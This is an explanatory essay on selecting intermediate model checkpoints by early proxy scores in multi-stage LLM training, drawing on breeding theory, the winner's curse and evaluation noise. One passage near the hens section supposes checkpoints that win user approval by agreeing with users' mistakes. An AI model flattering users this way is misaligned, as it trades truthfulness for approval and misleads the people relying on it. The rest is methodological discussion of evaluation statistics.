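# Selecting intermediate checkpoints on proxy scores in multi-stage alignment pipelines

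## Training in stages and the choice of a checkpoint

Developers train large language models in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Most stages produce several versions of the model, because developers try different settings or save the weights at different points. They score these versions on a set of tests and train the highest-scoring one further. But they want the final model to be good, which includes aligned behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests and telling users the truth. A version that leads on an intermediate test can fall behind once training resumes. Animal and plant breeders face a similar problem when they choose young stock on early measurements, and they have a theory for it.

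In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to run code while solving mathematics problems. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and compared copies of the model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. After SFT, the copy from pass 16 was more accurate than the copy from pass 8, but RL training eventually collapsed when it started from the pass-1 or pass-16 copy. A team that could do only one RL run and followed the usual practice of choosing the top scorer would therefore have chosen a copy whose training collapsed. This result comes from one model on one kind of task, so it is little evidence of how often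 such failures happen.

### What each stage does

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Saving one takes little more than disk space, so developers keep many. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released 380 of them for six models with *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a pipeline from the first stage to the last.

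Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Midtraining keeps the same objective but changes the data. That model's midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and with more long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. During this stage, the team also increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the former and longer than the latter.

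Post-training covers everything after that. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its three usual parts for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT stage used about 2.25 million examples, many with long written-out reasoning, which the model learned to reproduce. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers and shifts probability from the worse answer towards the better one. The better answers came from a large Qwen 3 model and the worse ones from a very small Qwen 3 model. More SFT on the large model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the same kind of answers, paired with worse ones, improved it.

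In the RL stage, the model writes several answers to each prompt instead of imitating a supplied one. A checker scores the answers by comparing them with a known solution, running tests on code or, for open conversation, asking another model to judge. The update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers in a group get the same score, they provide no training signal, and Ettinger and colleagues discard the group. An RL run therefore needs a starting checkpoint that gets some attempts right and others wrong.

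Verma's practitioner's book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the three methods as teaching form, taste and judgment. In *Q&A 3*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert gives SFT a larger role, as the foundation from which the model learns a lot more through RL on harder problems. He also considers midtraining and SFT almost indistinguishable in some ways, since both introduce reasoning behaviour into a model.

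The stages also do not always run in a single sequence, and each fork requires another choice of checkpoint. The K2 Team trained five separate RL specialists from the last midtraining checkpoint of its largest model, averaged their weights into one model in a few minutes, and finished with SFT to fix the merged model's remaining weaknesses. Lambert reports that post-training in industry has "a shocking number of stages", with much forking and merging.

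### Where developers choose

Some choices concern the data. The K2 Team chose its pretraining data mix based on predicted benchmark scores for a full-size model. For SFT, Ettinger and colleagues started with a small base set of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time, and checked each result on their test suite.

Other choices concern how long and how hard to train. In a typical case, *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) tries SFT at four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), compares scores on three mathematics competitions after 3,000 steps, and uses the best rate for all the RL runs that follow. Often the choice is among copies of the model saved during training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts its DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint with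 the highest validation score among those saved every 200 steps.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe this as the ordinary way to build a language model and put it into formulas. In simplified notation, let *a* be a candidate at the early stage and *b* a recipe for the later one. Let E(*a*) be the early score, and F(*a*, *b*) the score of the final model. Then there are two procedures:

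- Stage by stage: choose *a* to make E(*a*) as large as possible, then, with that *a* fixed, choose *b* to make F(*a*, *b*) as large as possible.
- Jointly: choose the pair (*a*, *b*) that makes F(*a*, *b*) as large as possible.

The two procedures reach an equally good final model only if one of the later recipes, applied to the candidate with the highest E, produces the highest F of any combination. The first procedure doesn't check this, but it needs fewer training runs. With four early candidates and three later recipes, both procedures take four early runs, but going stage by stage takes three late runs and the joint search takes twelve.

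### Why they choose early

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT at four learning rates, each on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. They shortlisted candidates on their test suite, asked each a series of informal "vibe-test" questions, and settled on a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. The RL stage then took about five days. They later extended the best run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which used about 113,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as the whole SFT sweep. Giving each of the four SFT candidates an extension of that length would have cost about $900,000 at their quoted price of $2 per GPU-hour.

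They could not test every option inside the RL stage either, so they tried datasets on an intermediate SFT checkpoint, watched the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and reused the mixture they had developed for a 7-billion-parameter model on the larger one. Early scores therefore guide decisions within a stage as well as between stages.

Dividing the work between teams also encourages choosing the checkpoint with the highest SFT score, because a team judged on that score has little reason to hand over a lower-scoring one. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) reports that companies often assign SFT and RL to separate groups, each of which optimises its own metrics, and questions whether high SFT scores carry over to RL.

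The choice of a checkpoint can wait until after RL if there is enough compute to run RL on each candidate. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares six midtraining configurations only after RL, with two RL runs for each, in two settings. The same configuration, which used two passes over the midtraining data, performed best in both settings, ahead of the best configuration with four passes. The comparison came after RL because strong performance right after midtraining had not been enough to identify the best starting point.

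### Accuracy, pass@k and output entropy

The usual early score is accuracy, also called pass@1: the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the test score is the average over problems. The two measures can rank checkpoints differently. Take a test of two problems. Checkpoint A always solves the first and never the second, so its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@8 is also 50%. Checkpoint B solves each problem in 40% of attempts. Its pass@1 is only 40%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.6^8, or about 98%. A looks better on the usual score, while B has correct answers to both problems within reach for RL to reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends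 reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, since its two ends can move in opposite directions.

Nobody observes p directly, so evaluators sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random group of k among them would contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With eight answers, two of them correct, there are 70 groups of four, and 15 of those contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

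Output entropy measures how varied a model's sampled outputs are; a model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy at that point is zero if one token has all the probability and log 2 (about 0.69) if two tokens split it equally, and it grows as the probability spreads more widely. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages this entropy over the tokens of each answer and then over many answers.

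Entropy matters for RL because the algorithm has nothing to compare if the model's attempts are all identical. High entropy is not good in itself, since a model that guesses at random also has it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many RL algorithms reduce variety as they run, which leaves the model less able to explore. In an extreme case, entropy collapsed when the K2 Team ran mathematics RL on its smallest model from a late midtraining checkpoint, and the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

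### What an early score is taken to mean

A mathematics score after SFT measures the checkpoint's current mathematical ability, which is what a developer about to release it needs to know. A developer who is about to train the checkpoint further uses the same score as a forecast, and there are two quite different things to forecast.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues for judging a checkpoint by its potential ability after more training, not only by its immediate accuracy. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, treat "checkpoint selection", the choice of which model state should enter RL, as a separate task and say it has to weigh both current performance and the response to further training. Their comparison of fourteen RL training frameworks lists no mechanism for managing the starting model in any of them. In robotics, the prevailing practice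 is to deploy the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest success rate. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes it as unknown whether that checkpoint is also the best one to improve with RL, and tests four checkpoints per recipe and task to find out.

The other target is aligned behaviour after more training, which is further from what the test measures. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model scored 95.6 on a standard mathematics benchmark after SFT and 96.2 after the extended RL run, so its early score was close to its final one. Its safety score rose much more, from 64.8 after SFT to 65.3 after DPO, 68.8 after the first RL run and 83.6 after the extended one. The RL prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety set. Most of the change in safety therefore came after the team had to choose an SFT checkpoint, but these figures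 all come from one sequence of checkpoints, so they don't show whether another SFT candidate would have ended up safer.

### The breeder's version

A tree breeder wants timber from trees that may not be felled for thirty years, but has to decide which seedlings to keep after a few years. Height at that age is easy to measure. How well it guides the decision depends on how much of the difference in height comes from the trees themselves rather than from better soil, and on whether the genes that make a young tree tall also make an old one large.

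The standard deviation of a set of scores is their typical distance from the average. Strictly, it is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measurements follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A rank correlation applies the same idea to the two orderings, so it depends on which candidates came ahead of which, but not by how much.

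| In breeding | In model training |
|---|---|
| Candidate: a young animal or seedling | Candidate: a checkpoint or training recipe |
| Early trait, such as height at five years | Early score, such as accuracy after SFT |
| Target trait, such as timber at felling | Final behaviour, after all training stages |
| Genetic value: what the genes contribute to the trait | True value: the score without measurement noise and luck of the random seed |
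| Heritability: the share of variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences | Reliability: the share of variance in a score that comes from true differences between candidates |
| Genetic correlation: the correlation between genetic values for two traits | Between-stage correlation: the correlation between true values early and after later training |

Choosing a checkpoint is most like breeding with clones. The next training stage receives all of the checkpoint's weights, just as a cutting carries all the genes of its parent tree, whereas a calf gets half its genes from each parent. Training then changes those weights, while a tree keeps the same genes as it grows. But the comparison rests on the statistics of selecting early for a later result, which do not require biological inheritance.

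Reliability, like heritability, is specific to a particular population in a particular environment. Suppose the true values of a varied set of checkpoints have a variance of 4, and measurement noise and luck add 1. Reliability is then 4/5, or 0.8. If the same test is given to checkpoints from neighbouring steps of a single run, whose true values have a variance of only 0.25, the noise still adds 1 and reliability drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A benchmark that separates recipes well may therefore be nearly useless for choosing among the last few checkpoints of one recipe. The between-stage correlation also depends on which candidates are compared and on what the later stages do to them. Both quantities enter the formula breeders use to predict how far a later trait will move when they select on an early one.

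## How selecting on an early score changes a later trait

A breeder who keeps the tallest seedlings also changes other traits that share genes with early height, such as the timber yield decades later. Breeders call the change in the second trait a correlated response. When a team picks one checkpoint on an early score and trains it further, the correlated response is the improvement it can expect in the final model, compared with picking a checkpoint at random:

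expected gain = selection intensity × √(reliability of the early score) × between-stage correlation × standard deviation of true final values

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a team gives several checkpoints the same test after SFT and trains the top scorer with RL. X is the measured early score, AX is the true early value, AY is the true final value, and σ is a standard deviation. The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the top scorer is expected to beat the average, so its expected lead in points is i·σX. If the scores follow a normal distribution, i is about 0.56 for the best of two, 1.03 for the best of four, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred.

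Only part of that lead carries over to the final model. To find out how much, fit a straight line that predicts final values from early scores. The slope of this regression line is the covariance of the two quantities (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations) divided by the variance of the early score:

slope = cov(AY, X) / σX²

The measured score X is the true value AX plus noise. If the noise in the early test has no bearing on final behaviour, only AX contributes to the covariance, which is then rA·σAX·σAY, where rA is the between-stage correlation. Multiplying the slope by the lead gives

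gain = i·σX × rA·σAX·σAY / σX² = i × (σAX / σX) × rA × σAY

Reliability is σAX² / σX², so the ratio in brackets is its square root, which breeders write as hX. The result is

gain = i·hX·rA·σAY

Van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, derives the same formula for livestock with one extra step. A parent passes on half its genes, which halves the slope, but breeders select both parents, which restores it. Walsh (2016) shows that the square root appears because h is the correlation between a measured value and the true value behind it. So hX·rA is the correlation between the score the team sees and the final value it wants.

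Lambeth and Dill (2001), in *Prediction models for juvenile-mature correlations for loblolly pine growth traits*, use an equivalent form that they credit to the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

gain = i·hX·hY·rA·σPY

Here σPY is the standard deviation of the measured final values, including noise, and hY is the square root of the final measurement's reliability. Since hY·σPY equals σAY, the two forms always give the same number. A more reliable final test would not increase the gain from an early choice, because removing noise from the test raises hY and shrinks σPY by the same factor.

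### An example with ten checkpoints

Take ten SFT checkpoints whose true safety scores after RL would have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the early test has a reliability of 0.5 and the between-stage correlation is 0.6, training the top scorer gives an expected gain of

1.54 × √0.5 × 0.6 × 3 ≈ +2.0 points

This is an average over many such choices. With normal distributions, the chosen checkpoint would still end up worse than the average candidate about a quarter of the time.

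If the correlation were −0.4 instead and everything else stayed the same, the expected gain would be −1.3 points, compared with zero for choosing a checkpoint at random. A perfectly reliable early test would increase the expected loss to 1.8 points, because the team would pick the wrong checkpoint more consistently. Adding candidates would also increase the loss.

Alternatively, the team could run RL on all ten checkpoints and choose the one that scores best on a final test with a reliability of 0.8. The between-stage correlation then doesn't affect the expected gain, which is 1.54 × √0.8 × 3, or about 4.1 points. At a correlation of 0.6, choosing early gives a little under half that gain with a tenth of the RL runs.

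### When an early choice beats a late one

Dividing the gain from early (indirect) selection by the gain from selecting directly on the final trait gives

indirect gain / direct gain = (iX / iY) × (hX / hY) × rA

With the same number of candidates at both stages, the selection intensities cancel, and selecting on the early score works better than selecting on the final one only if hX·rA is greater than hY. This condition is demanding, since even a noiseless early test would need a between-stage correlation above 0.89 to beat a final test with a reliability of 0.8.

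Selecting on the early score is more likely to beat selecting on the final measure when the final trait is hard to measure. For example, if the final measure is a small audit by human testers with a reliability of 0.2, the early test has a reliability of 0.8, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.6, selecting on the early test gives 20% more gain in the final trait than selecting on the audit. A large enough audit would reverse this result.

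Van der Werf gives an example with cattle in which neither trait is a good enough stand-in for the other. Weight at weaning has a heritability of 0.40 and feed intake 0.25, with a genetic correlation of 0.50 between them. At a selection intensity of 1, selecting on weight shifts feed intake by 0.32 kg a day, compared with 0.50 kg when selecting on feed intake itself. Selecting on feed intake shifts weight by about 2.7 kg, compared with 6.8 kg when selecting on weight itself. Indirect selection therefore achieves 63% of the direct response for feed intake and 39% for weight. The genetic correlation is the same in both cases, but weight is the better proxy because it is more heritable.

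These comparisons hold the number of candidates fixed, but in practice a team can score far more checkpoints than it can train to the end. With the figures from the safety example, choosing the best of a hundred checkpoints on the early test gives an expected gain of about 3.2 points. Running RL on five checkpoints and choosing the best on the final test gives about 3.1, and running it on six gives 3.4. Scoring many checkpoints early can therefore make up for a mediocre correlation, provided the correlation is positive and the checkpoints really differ.

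### One ability in two environments

Livestock breeders long argued about whether to select animals under good conditions, where differences in growth show clearly, or under the poorer conditions in which the breed would live. Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, proposed treating performance in the two environments as two different traits with a genetic correlation between them. Selecting under good conditions is then indirect selection for performance under poor ones, and the ratio above can be used to compare it with direct selection. Falconer concluded that indirect selection could work better but probably seldom would, and that it could be justified only if heritability was expected to be much higher under the good conditions.

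Among breeding models, this is the closest match to an ability measured before and after a training stage. Mathematical accuracy after SFT and after RL count as two traits, even though they share a name and may come from the same test. Their correlation would be 1 if RL added the same number of points to every checkpoint, or if each checkpoint's gain were proportional to its early score. The correlation drops when checkpoints with similar early scores gain different amounts.

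A checkpoint's final value is its early value plus its gain during later training, so the slope of final values on early values is 1 plus the slope of gains on early values. The correlation between early and final values is therefore negative only if the gain shrinks, on average, by more than one point for each extra point of early value. If it shrinks by half a point, better checkpoints still tend to finish ahead.

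Some pairs can change rank even when the correlation is high. *Selection in different environments* (Falconer, 1990) used data on ten inbred lines of a tobacco species, grown under different sowing dates and planting densities. Between the two most extreme environments, the genetic correlation in plant height was 0.93, but 7 of the 45 pairs of lines changed order. At a correlation of 0.6, about 13 of 45 pairs would be expected to change order if the true values were normally distributed.

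Falconer (1960), in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, tested the two-trait theory directly. He raised some lines of mice on standard food and others on food diluted with ground oat husks, which cut their growth by about 20%. In each line he selected for growth between three and six weeks of age, using only the first litters. The second litters ate the other diet, so every generation provided a measurement of both traits. By the seventh generation, the lines that he had selected for faster growth differed from unselected mice as follows:

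| Diet during selection | Extra growth on standard food | Extra growth on diluted food |
|---|---|---|
| Standard food | 2.26 g | 0.64 g |
| Diluted food | 1.55 g | 3.07 g |

On each diet, the mice selected on that diet did best, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the responses on either diet will give the same estimate of the genetic correlation. For the first four generations, the two estimates were nearly the same. Using the gap between lines selected for fast and slow growth, Falconer obtained 0.67 from one diet and 0.65 from the other. For generations 4 to 13 he obtained 1.25, which is impossible for a correlation, and −0.02.

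Falconer had pointed out that the equations are valid only for the first response from a single starting population, because selection changes the heritabilities and the genetic correlation by amounts the theory cannot predict. Choosing once among a set of checkpoints is like that first response, where the theory did well. But if a team refines its recipes over many releases, always using the same early tests, its situation is closer to generation 13, and the correlation it measured at the start may no longer apply.

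The mouse experiment also seemed to favour selecting under harsh conditions, since most of the improvement made on diluted food carried over to standard food and little carried over the other way. Falconer recommended this in 1960, but when he reviewed seven published experiments in 1990, he found no theoretical justification for the rule. Selecting against the effect of the environment (for high performance in bad conditions, or low performance in good ones) had changed average performance more than selecting with it in 14 comparisons, less in 5 and equally in 2. Without a theoretical reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, these results don't establish that developers should make their early tests as hard as possible.

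### Early selection in pines

Tree breeders select early even though it costs them accuracy, because waiting costs them more. In 1980 Clem Lambeth used published data on several conifer species to relate the correlation between early and late height to the ratio of the two ages. Lambeth and Dill give the equation as

correlation = 1.02 + 0.306 × ln(younger age / older age)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a loblolly pine that foresters fell at 32, this puts the correlation between height at age 6 and final height at about 0.51. If reliability and selection intensity are the same at both ages, a breeder who selects at 6 makes about half as much progress per generation as one who waits until 32. But breeding the next generation takes about four years, so the early breeder starts a new generation every 10 years and the patient one every 36. Progress per year is 0.51 × 36/10, or about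 1.8 times as fast.

Lambeth and Dill checked the equation against 15 field trials in North Carolina, with trees measured between the ages of 2 and 20. Lambeth had used correlations between measured heights because few genetic correlations were available. The genetic correlations were higher, and the best age for selection fell from 5–7 years to 4–6. Both estimates are extrapolations, because none of the trees had reached age 32.

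For a developer, the equivalent of forestry's progress per year is progress per unit of compute. An early score that captures half the available gain is well worth using if it avoids nine RL runs out of ten, and the team may be able to use the saved compute for another round of improvements. The argument for selecting early is the same in both fields, but the correlations may be lower for checkpoints than for trees, for two reasons.

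A tree's final height includes its early height. Lambeth and Dill note that this automatically creates some correlation, especially between measurements close in age. A score after RL isn't guaranteed to include the gains measured after SFT, because further training can undo what earlier training achieved.

The other is that the correlations varied a lot between sites. At some sites they were close to 1 at every age, and at others they fell quickly. Lambeth and Dill could not identify why, and they concluded that no general equation would accurately predict the correlation at a particular site. If decades of data on one measurement in one species do not produce a dependable formula, a correlation that one laboratory estimated for one model family is unlikely to hold for another and needs to be checked again. Checking it requires following some candidates to the end. Lambeth, in *Early Testing*,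 complained that a scarcity of mature trials was holding back the whole subject.

Foresters also care about traits other than height, and early selection for growth can work as intended and still damage a trait that the breeder didn't score. In *Quantitative Genetic Structure of Stem Form and Branching traits in Douglas-fir Seedlings*, Vargas-Hernandez, Adams and Joyce recommend adding stem form and branching to the selection criteria for Douglas-fir to avoid harming wood quality.

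### Hens in shared cages

Laying hens are a well-studied case of selection producing the opposite of what breeders wanted. An egg count measures one hen's output, but a farmer needs the whole cage to do well, and a hen may thrive at the expense of the others. Feather pecking among caged hens can turn into cannibalism.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, set out the theory. Each bird's genes have a direct effect on its own record and a social effect on the record of every cage mate. If breeders choose individual birds from cages of n unrelated hens, the response has the same sign as

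variance of direct effects + (n − 1) × covariance of direct and social effects

The covariance is negative if birds that do well themselves tend to harm their neighbours. In a cage of nine, the whole expression becomes negative once the covariance is below minus one-eighth of the direct variance. Each bird has eight neighbours, so this can happen even if the harm to each one is small. When the expression is negative, selection has a negative accuracy, as in the checkpoint example with a correlation of −0.4.

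Experiments have produced such reversals. Ellen and colleagues cite one in which selecting individual flour beetles for larger populations led to smaller ones, and another in which quail kept in groups of 16 became slightly lighter under selection for higher weight. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes another quail experiment, in which breeders selected one line on direct effects alone and another on both direct and social effects. Over 23 cycles, the line selected on both gained about 0.5 grams per hatch. The line selected on direct effects alone gained no weight, and its mortality rose by about 0.3 deaths per hatch. Both changes are only about twice their standard errors, so the evidence from this experiment is moderate.

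In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) made the family the unit of selection. He housed each sire's daughters together and kept or rejected them as a group, so aggression within a family reduced its chance of being kept. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival occurred by the third generation.

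Muir's comparison line was unselected and lived in single-bird cages, so the experiment doesn't show what selecting individual hens would have done, though people often cite it as a comparison of group and individual selection. It also can't rule out that conditions in the shared cages improved over the years. A later comparison helps with this second problem. Durham (2009), in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, reports that a gentler line developed by Muir and the biologist Heng-wei Cheng had significantly lower mortality than both a control group and a commercial line. The advantage was therefore real, but the gentler line's mortality in communal cages was still 20%, so the 8.8% figure is not a safe expectation.

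The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints, although the mechanism does not, since checkpoints don't share cages or peck each other. Suppose a developer wants a model that is both helpful and truthful but selects on users' approval alone. If the checkpoints with the highest approval earn it partly by agreeing with users' mistakes, the score leaves out a loss of truthfulness that the target counts. If that loss is large enough, the score correlates negatively with the target, and more precise approval ratings would then make selection lower the target further. As with the hens, the remedy would be to use a score that includes the loss.

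### How far the comparison with breeding holds

A seedling that grew tall in good soil does not pass the soil on to its offspring, but a checkpoint that benefited from a lucky random seed keeps the weights that the seed produced. If the team continues from those weights, some of the luck may last, and that part behaves like a true difference between candidates. If the team reruns the winning recipe with a new seed, it loses the luck. The same early score can therefore be more reliable for choosing a checkpoint than for choosing a recipe.

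After choosing a checkpoint, a developer can still change the learning rate, the reward or the length of the RL stage, whereas a forester has little control over the thirty years of weather that follow selection. Each change defines a new final trait in Falconer's sense, with its own correlation to the early score. A correlation measured in short RL runs may not apply to long ones, and estimating the correlation for long runs requires training several candidates through the actual later stage.

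Breeders can usually rely on averages more than developers can. In the mouse experiment, Falconer made twelve matings per line in every generation and kept about one mouse in four, so good and bad luck largely cancelled out. A laboratory may choose just once, taking one checkpoint out of four. The formula still gives the right expectation, but the result of a single choice can be far from it. Checkpoints saved close together in one run may also differ so little in their final values that even a perfect choice among them would gain almost nothing.

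The most serious weakness is the assumption that final values depend linearly on early scores. Suppose ten checkpoints have early scores from 1 to 10. The first nine finish RL with final scores equal to their early ones, and the tenth collapses to zero. The correlation across all ten is +0.45, and the regression line predicts that the top scorer will finish about 2 points above average. Instead, it finishes last, 4.5 points below average. The tool-use experiment by Cheng and colleagues was somewhat similar, since RL collapsed when it started from the top-scoring SFT checkpoint. The top scorer is always at the end of the range, where a team has the fewest other candidates for checking whether the relationship is still linear.

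## Measurement noise and the effect of picking the top scorer

The checkpoint with the highest early score usually leads partly by luck. It may have guessed right more often than the others, or the test may have happened to include a few more questions that suited it. Good and bad luck roughly cancel out across the whole group, but the top scorer is more likely to have had good luck, so its score overstates its true value on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

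### How much the winner's score overstates

Of the top scorer's expected lead of i·σX points, the real part is on average a fraction equal to the test's reliability, and the rest is luck:

expected overstatement = (1 − reliability) × i × σX

Suppose the true scores of ten checkpoints and the noise in the test each have a standard deviation of 2 points. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and reliability is 0.5. The winner will lead the average by about 4.4 points, of which 2.2 are luck. With a hundred checkpoints, the lead grows to about 7.1 points, of which 3.5 are luck. Adding candidates still produces a better winner, but its measured score overstates its true score by more.

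If the team gives the winner a fresh test of the same kind, the winner's score will on average fall halfway back to the group's average. This regression to the mean happens even though the checkpoint hasn't changed. A team that retested the winner only after RL could blame RL for a 2.2-point drop that a retest before RL would also have shown.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same formula for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the rewrite that scores best. They note that it follows from the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection equals heritability times the parents' measured lead. They also compare the theory with actual runs, allowing for the rule that a rewrite had to beat the existing instructions. For the first accepted rewrites, the theory predicted an average overstatement of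 9.0 points on a 16-question test, and they observed 9.1. On 256 questions, it predicted 1.3 and they observed 0.1. Predictions for some individual settings were off by several points, so the formula is a better guide to the average overstatement than to the overstatement in any one setting.

Public leaderboards have far more candidates. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the overstatement by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, 7 times by less than 0.9 points. The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four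 times as many tasks.

A team can correct for luck by shrinking each candidate's lead towards the average. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving prompts, multiplies each lead by τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of true effects and s is the standard error of that candidate's measurement. This doesn't change the order of the candidates if they are all scored on the same test, but it can if the tests are unequal. For example, if τ is 2 points, a candidate that leads by 5 points on a short test with a standard error of 4 has an expected true lead of 1.0, while one that leads by 3 points on a longer test with a standard error of 1 has an expected true lead of 2.4.

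### How large the noise is

Take a test of 300 questions on which two checkpoints get different results for 10%, or 30 questions. The other 270 don't affect the comparison. If the checkpoints are equally good, each of the 30 is like a coin toss between them. The gap between heads and tails in 30 tosses has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5, and 5.5 questions out of 300 is 1.8 percentage points. In general,

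standard error of the difference ≈ √(share of questions that flip / number of questions)

The exact version subtracts the squared difference in accuracy from the share that flips, which hardly matters when the two checkpoints are close.

A lead between two checkpoints would have to reach about 3.6 points before the chance of luck alone producing a gap that large fell below 5%. Detecting a one-point lead with the same confidence would take about 3,800 questions. Gaps due to luck can be larger when more than two checkpoints are compared. If ten equally good checkpoints differed from one another on 10% of the 300 questions, the top scorer would beat the group's average by about 2 points and the lowest scorer by about 4.

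The calculation relies on both checkpoints answering the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. Evaluators who treat two models' scores as independent need a difference of about 11 points for significance at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because a model's answers to the same question vary, which Wang finds typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Neighbouring checkpoints can supply the extra answers. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the better run's lead from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

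Measurement noise does not include the variation between training runs, which matters when a team is choosing a recipe it will run again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when the same fine-tuning was repeated with only the random seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error implied by the benchmark's 1,000 questions. Alignment scores also vary with the seed. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned five copies of each model with different seeds and measured how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, the scores of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A team that tried two safety recipes once each could easily mistake a gap that size for an effect of the recipe.

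Repeating runs is expensive, so a team with only one run may have to estimate noise from how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses this estimate and compares it with the variation among ten models trained from different random initial weights and among ten trained on the same data in different orders.

### Choosing among the checkpoints of one run

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measures how much a team gains by choosing among the checkpoints of a single run. It covers 75 SFT runs in 24 configurations of model, task and training settings. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and were fine-tuned on just under 3,000 examples of mathematics or commonsense reasoning. Each run produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. In the median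 run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst.

To benefit from that gap, a team has to find a better checkpoint using a limited number of validation questions, which it sets aside for this purpose. Chang and colleagues compared three ways of doing so:

- **Validation accuracy:** keep the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly.
- **Agreement:** keep the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. This needs no answer key.
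- **Validation loss:** keep the checkpoint that gives the highest probability to the reference answers.

They scored each chosen checkpoint on separate test questions and compared it with the last checkpoint of the same run. The table gives their results for 60 mathematics runs with complete records, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The full validation set had 305 to 313 questions.

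| Method | Gain from using the full set instead of 32 questions | Gain over validation loss | Gain over keeping the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | none | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

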